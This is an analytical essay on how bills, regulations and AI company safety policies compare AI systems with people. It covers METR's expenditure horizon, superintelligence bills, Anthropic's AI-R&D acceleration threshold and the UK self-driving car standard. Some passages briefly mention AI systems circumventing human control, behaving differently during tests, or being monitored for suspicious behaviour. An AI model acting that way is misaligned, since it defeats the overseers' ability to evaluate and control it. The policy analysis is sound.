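METR (2026) proposed measuring how far an agent's advantage extends by its expenditure horizon, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Below that budget the agent achieves more for the same money, and above it the person does. METR explains the pattern with a comparison to picking apples. An agent may pick the low apples quickly but be unable to reach the high ones, so it collects more than a person on a small budget, but further spending adds very little.

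METR estimated how much human work it takes to improve on records in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on fixed hardware. Contestants had cut the training time from about 45 minutes in May 2024 to under two minutes. METR interviewed two leading contestants and had an AI model estimate the work behind each record. METR concluded that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that costs $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

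Six AI models then worked on the March 2026 record, and METR spent up to $10,000 on each run. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came from random variation in training times. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 made the largest improvement, about 1.5%, followed by GPT-5.5 with about 1%. People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the contest, so METR judged the agents' effect on overall progress to be small. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that METR didn't test newer models such as Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.

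The results depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work, so METR recalculated the two best models' horizons with other figures:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With a budget of $1,000, a person would beat Opus 4.8 if a 1% improvement costs $1,000 of human work. If it costs $2,500, the person would achieve only 0.4% and lose, even though the agent's work is the same. The assumed cost also changes which model has the longer horizon, with GPT-5.5 ahead under the first assumption and Opus 4.8 ahead under the others.

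The $2,500 figure could easily be too low. It is based mainly on the hours people spent on particular records, which averaged 24 for the six records METR asked about. One of the two contestants also reported spending about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas. Spread over that person's 18 records, this would add 28 hours to each and could more than double the cost. The agents' horizons would then be considerably longer. METR also counted the agents' computing costs, which made up about 70–90% of the cost of most runs, but ignored the contestants' much smaller ones.

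Other adjustments would count against the agents. The contest's maintainer would have accepted changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, and would have rejected some of the rest because they were fitted too closely to the contest's target. METR also compared people with agents working alone, although many researchers work with agents. An expenditure horizon exists only if people overtake agents at larger budgets. If an agent stayed ahead at every budget, METR would instead compare what each 1% improvement costs with an agent and with a person.

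## Laws and company policies that compare AI with people

Legislators and companies that write rules comparing AI with people have to specify the reference group in the rule itself, because a court, a regulator or a safety team will later have to apply it, whereas researchers can explain their choice when they report their results. Three bills on superintelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses people very widely, differ widely in how they word the comparison. None of them has become law.

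### What S. 2938 defines and what it regulates

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2938 on 29 September 2025. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) gives artificial superintelligence three characteristics. A system must have all three, or be easy to modify so that it does:

- It can "operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches of time", pursuing broad objectives in settings that are open-ended.
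- It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks".
- It may be able to change its own functions in ways that could plausibly get around human control.

The first characteristic sounds like a description of a good employee, but the bill doesn't define any of its terms. "Long" could refer to the length of a task, a run or a period of service. It could describe the work of an agent that takes three hours to finish a task that would take a person 40, or of a simple program that has monitored a server for three years. The bill sets no success rate for "effectively", although an agent's time horizon can be several times longer at 50% success than at 80%. It also doesn't specify how much human help an agent can have while working "autonomously". Luna, the agent that manages a shop in San Francisco, might not qualify, because people sort out the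 wages when it cancels a shift. A "broad objective" could be keeping a company's books correct or making the whole company profitable.

The second characteristic doesn't specify which people to compare a system with, or how to count "most". The word "or" makes the counting harder. Suppose a regulator lists 1,000 tasks in ten domains, and 600 of the tasks are in programming. A system that can do only the programming tasks matches people on most tasks, but in only one of the ten domains. It arguably fits the wording, though few people would call it superintelligent. If the regulator had listed 100 tasks in each domain, the same system would match people on only a tenth of the tasks, and still in only one domain.

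Under the bill, these domains or tasks include ones related to decision-making, learning and adaptive behaviour. It isn't clear whether a system has to match people at all three or they are only examples. This would matter for a model like GPT-5, which Hendrycks and colleagues gave full marks for mathematics but zero for storing new memories. The bill's opening section also refers to human-level capabilities in "virtually all domains", which is a higher standard than "most".

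"Easily" is also vague. A better scaffold can greatly improve an agent, but a change that takes a specialist team a day may be too hard for nearly all of a model's users.

However, developers' duties under the bill depend on computing power, not on this definition. The bill applies to anyone who develops a system that took more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as adding two numbers) to train. These developers must take part in a testing programme at the Department of Energy and hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) on request. A developer that doesn't comply can't release its system, and violations cost at least $1 million a day.

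The definition of superintelligence guides only the programme's work. The programme would help Congress judge whether AI systems could become superintelligent, and would propose responses, possibly including nationalisation. Whether the bill covers a system depends on how much computation was used to train it, so it would cover a mediocre model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations but not a bookkeeping agent that outperformed every human bookkeeper after training with 10^25. The Secretary of Energy could propose a different test, perhaps one that compares systems with people, but it would take effect only if a joint resolution approving it became law.

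The ban on release doesn't cover a company's use of its own model. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), a mostly favourable commentary, criticises the bill for not requiring disclosure before training or internal use. The criticism seems right about internal use, but the bill's text is a little less clear on training than the commentary suggests, because anyone who takes steps to start a large training run already counts as a developer and might have to answer the department's requests.

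The Senate referred S. 2938 to its Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

### From "most" to "a broad range"

A September 2026 bill from Sanders and Casar uses similar language but is much harsher, as it would ban any person or company from developing or deploying superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if it matches or exceeds human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or could easily be modified to do so. A system also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Neither test in the summary mentions working alone for long periods.

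If a regulator divided office work into 100 fields and a system matched competent people in 30 of them, from translation to programming, its range would be broad but would not cover most fields. The word "broad" therefore poses the greatest legal risk to companies that sell today's general-purpose models. GPT-5.2, for example, matched or beat professionals on most GDPval tasks but failed nearly all the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A prosecutor could cite the GDPval result as evidence of broad ability, and a defence lawyer could cite the Remote Labor Index to dispute it.

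"Broad" could also cover a chatbot that answers expert questions in many fields but acts only when a person instructs it. S. 2938 would exclude that chatbot because it doesn't work autonomously. A small company that adapts someone else's open-weight model might also be at risk if its version could easily be improved to the required level.

This uncertainty matters because people who tried to evade the ban could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had rules and a process for reviewing models. Out-Law News' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI* judged the bill unlikely to gain much support, because it conflicts with the pro-AI agenda of the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress. This bill too will lapse on 3 January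 if Congress hasn't passed it.

Britain's Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill covers systems that could seriously damage the country's security because they can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". It does not compare AI with people. ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of extinction from superintelligent AI, drafted the bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it in Parliament. Out-Law News reports that the bill would create criminal offences and restrict the precursors of such systems as well.

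This definition concerns what a system could do to the authorities, so it gives quite different results from the American definitions. It might exclude an agent that matched people in every office job, if the authorities could still control the agent, and include a much narrower system that could disable the police's communications but do nothing else. Sobel described superintelligence to Parliament as able to improve itself, copy itself and resist attempts to shut it down, but the quoted definition doesn't require any of this. A regulator would need to predict how well the authorities could respond, but wouldn't need to measure a typical person's performance.

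The British bill is a private member's bill, meaning an individual MP, not the government, introduced it. Such bills rarely become law because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack the government's support.

### Laws that use compute and revenue

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States apply to developers or models that meet proxy thresholds, such as amounts of computing power or revenue, which are easier to measure than a model's performance against a person.

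The EU's AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model falls into this category if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines as matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models, so the comparison is with other AI and not with people. The Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in S. 2938, but the developer can try to rebut the presumption.

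The European Commission can also designate a model that falls below the compute threshold. The Act lists criteria for this decision, including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, benchmark results, the number of users, and the model's autonomy and access to tools. Autonomy is only one of several criteria, and the Act doesn't set a required task length or success rate. Reach is the only criterion with a numerical presumption. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

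California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, uses training compute and company revenue to decide which rules apply. A frontier model is one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, has annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers have the most duties, such as publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also uses compute and revenue. Under these rules, two companies could train identical models and have different duties because one has more revenue.

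SB 53 compares AI with people in one part of its definition of catastrophic risk, which covers an AI system acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. This part concerns the system's actions rather than its skill, so applying it doesn't require measuring how well a typical person performs.

### How AI companies word their thresholds

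AI companies' policies compare AI with people much more directly, especially with the researchers who build AI. A company knows what its researchers do, and AI that could do their work might speed up the development of more powerful AI.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels for AI that improves AI. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. It reaches "Critical" if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if, for several months, it enables a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024.

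The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has two levels. The first applies when AI has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate. The second applies when AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at a roughly comparable cost.

Anthropic's 2025 *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model that had passed one of the policy's thresholds only after putting stronger safeguards in place. The first threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic. This standard is hard to apply, even for a company that employs such researchers, because they learn a lot in a year. An agent might match a new researcher in their first week and fall behind by their sixth month.

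Anthropic judged whether AI had reached this level partly by surveying its own staff. METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and found that the survey was weak evidence because of its small sample, the way it framed its questions and how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers. METR also argued that AI could greatly speed up research before it could fully automate it. For example, an assistant that lets ten researchers do the work of twenty may make research much faster, even if it can't replace any of them.

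On 24 February, Anthropic (2026) released version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it describes as voluntary. Business Today's *AI that can replace entire research teams* quotes the policy as covering AI that can fully automate, "or otherwise dramatically accelerate", the work of large, top-tier research teams. In April, Anthropic clarified what it meant by doubling the rate of progress, after readers had found the wording unclear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July.

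The current threshold has two parts, and reaching either is enough. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, describes the first as a model that could stand in for all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. This is far beyond replacing one junior researcher. The second part is a doubling in the pace of progress, and it has several conditions:

- AI capabilities improve as much in one year as they would in two years at the baseline pace.
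- The baseline takes into account both the progress Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest sustained progress it has seen without that help.
- Automation plausibly explains a substantial part of the doubling, so hiring or more computing power can't be the whole explanation.
- If the trend continued, progress would probably accelerate further.
- Anthropic either observes the doubling or expects it.

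This second part compares Anthropic's speed with its own earlier speed, not with a person's performance. The companies' numbers also differ. A developer whose progress had doubled would meet Anthropic's condition on pace but fall far short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's "Critical" level.

### A figure just below two

In autumn 2026, Anthropic had to apply the second part of its threshold to itself. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered the period up to 15 July. The public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

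*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version was less definite, with a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR read the private version and calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that rate, a year of work produces only about 11 days less progress than two years at the baseline pace. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

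In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had crossed the threshold. It did not find that Anthropic had got the answer wrong. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the models hadn't crossed it by then.

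METR also spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It published the results on 5 November in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The estimates from the two investigations are close to one another, but the range around them is wide:

| Estimate | Pace compared with earlier progress |
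|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | Less than 2 times |
| METR's calculation from the private report | 1.97 times |
| Growth in benchmark scores since October 2025 | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, October | About 2 times (possibly as low as 1.3 or as high as 3) |

The benchmark figure comes from Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index and includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Most of the staff who worked on METR's assessment thought Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

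Anthropic's policy makes a slightly different comparison, using progress without much help from AI as its baseline. If AI had already made research slightly faster before October 2025, the acceleration relative to that baseline would be larger than METR's figure. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports that METR might have overestimated the change, either because the acceleration might apply only to well-specified tasks that are easy to grade or because Anthropic might have underestimated its earlier progress.

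The policy also requires a judgement about the cause. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as a cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speed-up. If progress has doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8 times the baseline. This satisfies Anthropic's wording, which requires only that automation explain a substantial part of the doubling, but it wouldn't satisfy a rule that required AI to double progress by itself.

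Employees' estimates were far higher. The Indian Express reports that people using Anthropic's most capable internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average. If the model saves time mainly on work that wasn't holding research back, a large gain for each person could produce a much smaller gain overall. People can also misjudge how much a tool helps them. Anthropic's policy distinguishes a doubling in progress from a doubling in researchers' productivity, and on these figures the two measures differ sixfold.

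People who read the same evidence disagreed about the threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in the newsletter thezvi, thought Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

### Met on expectation

Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and its position changed between versions of its prospectus, which Zinner compared. On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, it said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones.

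The day before, Anthropic had published a report on its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2. The company didn't consider the model to have met the threshold, though it called this assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

A good reason to let a company act on expectations is that benchmark scores measure how quickly finished models improved. By the time the scores show a doubling, the research that caused it is over. If progress is accelerating, a safety measure that is triggered only by such proof will come late.

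The same rule makes it hard to say when Anthropic should have acted. In August, its central estimate was already just below two, so a little more acceleration would have been enough for it to expect a doubling. But Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, and it may have learned more from the models it finished training between July and October. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because the prospectus doesn't specify which future models Anthropic had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when.

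METR's assessment can't fill this gap either. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Zinner notes that the material METR couldn't share included forecasts for future models, which a decision based on expectation depends on. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. McCandlish also promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

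Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop developing AI. Under its policy, Anthropic instead plans what it calls an "eyes on everything" state, in which it records critical AI development work and uses AI to look for security threats and suspicious behaviour by employees and AI systems. It also plans more security research and more systematic tests of whether its models behave as intended. The policy includes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic doesn't commit to following them if other companies don't. On 10 November, Anthropic was still working out the implications of its decision.

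Later that month, Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next frontier model from November to January and moved more than 100 additional employees to safety projects. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that chief executive Dario Amodei said the delay was meant to meet a higher standard of safety and was not a response to any incident. Amodei also called for a law that would let regulators block the training and internal use of models with unacceptable risks. S. 2938 would block only a model's release, but the unreleased models in METR's assessment were already helping Anthropic's researchers.

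## A human standard already in law: the careful and competent driver

Britain already has a law that compares machines with competent people, but only for driving. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires the transport secretary to prepare a statement of principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must be written with the aim of making self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and making roads in Great Britain safer than they would be without these vehicles.

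Meeting the first aim doesn't guarantee the second. Suppose average drivers have ten crashes per million miles, and careful and competent ones have six. Over 100 million miles, self-driving cars that matched the careful and competent drivers would have 600 crashes, where average drivers would have 1,000. But if cheap robotaxis drew people away from trains and added another 100 million miles of car travel, there would be 1,200 crashes in total.

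### Where the phrase comes from and what it decides

British courts already judge human drivers by a standard with nearly the same wording. Under the Road Traffic Act 1988, driving is careless if it falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. It is dangerous if it falls far below that standard and such a driver would find the danger obvious. A court applies this test to what one person did on one occasion, whereas the 2024 Act requires predicting how a vehicle will drive.

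The Act grew out of a review by the Law Commissions, the bodies that recommend legal reforms in England and Wales and in Scotland. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), a consultation paper from June, lists the three standards that the commissions put forward:

- as safe as a competent and careful human driver
- as safe as a human driver who never causes an accident through their own fault
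- safer overall than the average human driver

Everyone who responded to the commissions agreed that self-driving vehicles should be safer than human drivers in general, but disagreed about the details. The commissions therefore recommended in January 2022 that the transport secretary set the standard. The government of the time proposed the first option, which 56% of respondents supported and 39% opposed.

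The standard matters most when a company applies for authorisation and the transport secretary decides whether the vehicle can travel safely and legally with nobody monitoring it. According to the explanatory notes to the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, authorisation moves legal responsibility for the driving from the person in the car to a named company. Anyone who must be ready to take over cannot be prosecuted for how the car drove itself.

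The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines travelling "safely" as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard", not as matching a careful and competent driver. The transport secretary must have "particular regard" to the principles when judging this, but they don't settle the decision by themselves.

### What people thought the words meant

Between June and September 2025, the department asked for evidence on the standard and received 80 responses. Its summary of them, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), records three main views. Some respondents thought the standard was too low, because machines don't get distracted and the public expects more of them. Others thought it was a realistic balance between safety and getting the vehicles into use. A few thought nobody could define the standard objectively, and some of them pointed out that even the case law on careless and dangerous driving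 contains no absolute standard.

Several respondents wanted to avoid the comparison with people altogether. Industry respondents preferred to rely on the safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a manufacturer submits to show its system is safe. Others warned that self-driving vehicles might vary less than human drivers and so be consistently wrong in certain situations. The narrow bookkeeper has the same problem, but it could be worse on the road because every car with the same software might make the same mistake.

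The department also commissioned research with the public, partly because earlier work had found that people didn't understand the benchmark. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) describes six workshops with 84 people in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk, with drivers and non-drivers meeting separately. One participant thought half of all drivers were careful and competent, while others thought the phrase should mean the top 5%.

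The share of participants who considered the benchmark reasonable for self-driving vehicles rose from 38% before the workshops to 73% afterwards. Some of the increase probably came from the organisers' explanation, which included a graph placing careful and competent drivers well above average. The researchers concluded that the phrase needed further explanation and measurable criteria. The sample was too small and unrepresentative to show what the whole country thinks.

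Official documents differ on how high the standard is. The workshop report recommends criteria that make it equivalent to that of "the very best drivers". The consultation paper says only that it is higher than the average, because the average includes drivers who are distracted, drunk or otherwise impaired. A sober and attentive driver of ordinary skill might meet the consultation paper's standard but not the workshop report's.

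### Ten principles and no number

In June 2026 the department proposed a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers, although the Act would have allowed a higher one. It argued that nobody had defined a higher standard, and that adopting one would delay the vehicles' safety benefits and put requirements on developers beyond the international rules.

A week later, on 24 June, a UN forum adopted those rules. They are the first global regulation for fully autonomous vehicles and should take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The regulation, as quoted in the consultation paper, requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". It also requires manufacturers to have a safety management system and to report on how their vehicles perform in use.

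The UN regulation doesn't specify who this driver is either. A working paper summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it applies the concept. One approach is to compare the vehicle with a reference driver. Respondents to the British call for evidence said courts consider 1.6 seconds a reasonable time to respond to a hazard. At 30 mph, a reference driver with that response time would travel about 21 metres before reacting, compared with 7 metres for a system that reacts in half a second. But comparing reaction times alone would miss that a careful driver who saw children playing near the road would already have slowed down.

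The other approach is to describe how a good driver behaves, and the department chose this one for its principles. Both the workshop participants and most respondents to the call for evidence had described careful and competent driving through behaviours, and testers can check these before a vehicle is in use. The department identified five themes in their answers and added principles for matters specific to self-driving vehicles. The ten draft principles can be grouped as follows:

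| Theme | Draft principles |
|---|---|
| Vehicle control | Maintain control at all times |
| Hazards | Predict, detect and respond to hazards proactively |
| Traffic rules | Follow traffic laws and the Highway Code |
| Other road users | Behave predictably; interact safely with all road users, particularly those most at risk; interact safely with emergency services |
| Road conditions | Adapt to the road and the weather |
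| Specific to self-driving vehicles | Drive autonomously only within the limits of the design; take account of the territory |
| Overall outcome | Improve road safety in Great Britain for all |

The last principle on the department's list, about territory, comes closest to defining the human driver used for comparison. Under this principle, data on human drivers should come from comparable places and circumstances, and should sufficiently represent British drivers who are unimpaired and undistracted and who follow the rules.

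The Dutch vehicle authority is considering a different definition, based on a driver good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. This is easier to apply than a general description because the programme already has an admission standard, but it probably describes a much better driver than the British wording does.

The draft principles set no pass marks. In *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, Clinch and Chamberlayne criticise the instruction to "be considerate around" vulnerable road users as weaker than the intended standard. The Department for Transport assumes vehicles that behave like careful and competent drivers will be as safe as those drivers overall. That seems likely for ordinary driving, but a vehicle could behave well in every test and still fail in a rare, untested situation.

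### How far a car must drive to prove it is safe

Some people suggested a numerical target instead, such as a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers. The department decided against this, mainly because British trials are too small to produce enough data. Crash rates also vary by type of road, and some police forces have had problems recording collisions. Collision figures only become available after vehicles have been driving for some time, which is too late for the first authorisations.

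Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how much driving such evidence would take. They used the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. If a fleet had the same death rate, r, as human drivers, its chance of driving m miles without a death would be:

P(no deaths) = e^(−rm)

This chance falls to 5% at about 275 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years. The same reasoning gives the 300 runs needed to show that an agent fails less than 1% of the time.

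Driverless fleets have since produced much more evidence. The consultation paper cites research by the US robotaxi company Waymo on the 56.7 million miles its cars drove without a human driver up to January 2025. The cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians, and 82% fewer that injured cyclists.

These data are much more informative about injuries than about deaths. Suppose human drivers would have had 14 serious-injury crashes over the same distance. An 85% reduction would leave about two. If Waymo's cars were no safer than human drivers, the chance of two or fewer would be about one in 10,000. But at the US death rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have caused an average of 0.6 deaths over 56.7 million miles. They would have had a 54% chance of causing none, so even a record of no deaths would have been weak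 evidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths.

Insurance claims are more common than serious injuries, so researchers can learn from them over shorter distances. A study of 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for the overall driving population. All of this evidence concerns one company in the United States, which also supplied the data. The department accepts that the results may not apply to other companies or to British roads.

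The comparison also uses the average driver, while the Act's standard is a careful and competent one. Koopman (2023) told the US Congress that the American death rate includes drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and old cars without modern safety features. Suppose impaired and distracted drivers cover 5% of all miles but cause 40% of deaths. The remaining drivers' death rate would be 63% of the average, and a fleet would need to drive about 435 million miles without a death, instead of 275 million, to show that it matched them. To calculate the real figure, researchers would need to know how far careful and competent drivers travel, which ordinary crash statistics don't record.

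### Monitoring and current status

Because a test before authorisation can't provide this evidence, the Act relies heavily on monitoring afterwards. The transport secretary must publish a yearly report on how authorised vehicles have performed, including whether they are meeting the Act's two aims. The government can suspend or change an authorisation and penalise companies that break the rules. Independent inspectors can investigate crashes without assigning blame.

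Respondents disagreed about what to monitor. Many wanted companies to report near misses, which are more common than crashes and could give earlier warning of a problem. Some industry respondents thought near misses were neither useful nor practical for judging these vehicles. Another respondent noted that near-miss data usually don't exist for human drivers, so a regulator could use near misses to see whether a fleet was improving but not whether it was better than people.

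The consultation closed on 9 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *UK Government Consults On Safety Principles For Automated Vehicles*. The technology trade body techUK supported the standard and the use of behaviours instead of numbers, but asked for more guidance. techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* explains that the department will analyse the responses and Parliament must approve the final statement. The government can't authorise any vehicle under the Act until Parliament does so. It plans to have the full framework in place in the second half of 2027, nearly nine years after the Law Commissions began consulting.

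Officials are already using the standard. Mondaq's *Self-driving Vehicles Take To The Road* reports that companies applying to run driverless pilots must show that their system is at least as safe as a competent and careful driver. Passengers in London have been able to book self-driving taxis since 3 September, but Anthony Gold's *Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026) notes that the taxis still carry a safety driver.

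### What driving has that office work lacks

Driving is one task, and a manufacturer can limit it further, for example by seeking authorisation for a system that drives only on motorways. Testers could then concentrate on motorways. A general-purpose agent may reconcile a bank account and then design a brochure, so testers can't list in advance everything it might do.

Human drivers also have to pass a licensing test. One respondent suggested assessing self-driving vehicles on the same 27 driving tasks as learners. Accountants take professional exams, but many office jobs require no licence. For those jobs, a regulator would have to create both the test and the pass mark.

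Governments count crashes and estimate how far people drive, so they can calculate a human crash rate, even if they can't calculate one for careful drivers alone. Nobody keeps a comparable national record of how many invoices bookkeepers process or how many they get wrong. Mistakes in accounts are also easier to miss than crashes, and the straying bookkeeper's errors could stay in the miscellaneous account for years.

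The difference in case law is smaller. Courts have judged many thousands of drivers, and their decisions give examples of careless and dangerous driving, though not an exact standard. English courts also judge accountants and other professionals by what a reasonably competent member of the profession would have done. A regulator could use those cases to assess an agent that only keeps books, but they would help much less with S. 2938's comparison across "most domains or tasks".

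## Why a threshold in words is hard to set

Courts and regulators have managed to live with "careful and competent" for driving, so it might seem that careful drafting could produce a similar threshold for agents in general. The argument against this has six premises:

1. A rule with heavy penalties must let a developer know in advance whether its system has crossed the line.
2. Task length, reliability, generalisation and goal-directedness come apart, so there is no single order in which to rank systems.
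3. The people on the other side of the comparison vary widely.
4. Test results change with the analyst's choices.
5. Proving high reliability on long tasks is slow and expensive, and developers replace their models in the meantime.
6. Developers can influence the results, and a model may behave differently during a test.

If all six premises are true, a developer often can't know beforehand whether its agent "works alone for long periods as well as a person". A rule based on that phrase would be unfair to honest developers and easy for dishonest ones to avoid. But some of the premises are much stronger than others.

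### Knowing where the line is

American constitutional law supports the premise about advance notice, at least for crimes. The government can't imprison someone under a law so vague that it doesn't give ordinary people fair notice of what it punishes. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people with three earlier convictions for violent felonies. That part covered crimes with a "serious potential risk" of physical injury, and the government had argued that possessing a short-barrelled shotgun was one of them. The Court found that the wording didn't make clear how to estimate a crime's risk or how much risk was enough.

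Sanders and Casar propose a criminal ban on AI that matches people "across a broad range of domains", but it isn't clear how to measure the match or how broad the range must be.

However, the justices objected mainly to making judges imagine an "ordinary case" of each crime and estimate its risk. They noted that applying an imprecise standard to real-world facts is a different matter. The U.S. Department of Justice had also pointed out that many statutes punish conduct that presents a general level of risk. Whether an agent kept one company's books as well as the previous bookkeeper is a question about real-world facts. But to judge whether it matches people on "most domains or tasks", somebody first has to invent the list of tasks, which is closer to imagining an ordinary case.

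The premise also depends on the penalty. If crossing the line only meant filing a report, a developer in doubt could simply file one.

In 2011 Nevada became the first American state to regulate driverless cars, with a law that defined artificial intelligence by comparison with people, as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". According to *The governance misspecification problem*, an article on how legal definitions fail, commentators soon noticed that the law also covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal it and pass a more detailed definition. The mistake was embarrassing but not disastrous, because it was obvious and could be corrected quickly.

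### No single ranking and no single human

An agent that does better than another on every dimension of intelligence is clearly better overall. *The Wicked Nature of AGI* (Doker, 2025) therefore goes too far in arguing that intelligence has too many dimensions for anyone to directly compare two entities. But an agent is less likely to lead on every dimension as the number of dimensions grows. If the dimensions were unrelated, the chance that one of two agents was ahead on all of them would be 1 in 8 for four dimensions and 1 in 512 for ten. Real abilities tend to rise together, so the true chances are higher.

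A threshold doesn't need a single ranking of agents. A driving examiner can fail a learner who steers perfectly but ignores a red light, without combining the two skills into one score. A law could set a minimum for each property, or give each one a weight. The difficulty is that different agents would meet the threshold under each method, and "as well as a person" doesn't specify which method to use.

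The phrase also leaves open which people to use for comparison, and gaps like this can change the verdict. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* takes the claim that AI systems were already AGI because they outperformed a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and tests it against several kinds of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025:

| What the definition measures | Were the systems AGI? |
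|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Replacement of human workers | Unclear without evidence from the labour market |
| Levels of performance and generality | No |
| A full profile of mental abilities | No |
| Efficiency at learning new skills | No |

A single author chose and scored the definitions, and AI has improved greatly since then. The exact verdicts therefore matter less than the fact that they differed for the same systems.

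Such disagreements only affect systems that fall inside the range of reasonable standards. If competent bookkeepers find between 60 and 90 errors in a set of accounts, an agent that finds 20 is below any reasonable standard, and one that finds 99 is above them all. Fast progress limits how long agents stay inside the range. Suppose a "long period" could reasonably mean anything from a 40-hour week to a 2,000-hour working year, which is 50 times longer, or 5.6 doublings. If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the leading agents would pass through the whole range in about 20 months. That is a short time for a legislature, but developers would release several generations of models during it, and the wording would matter most for those models.

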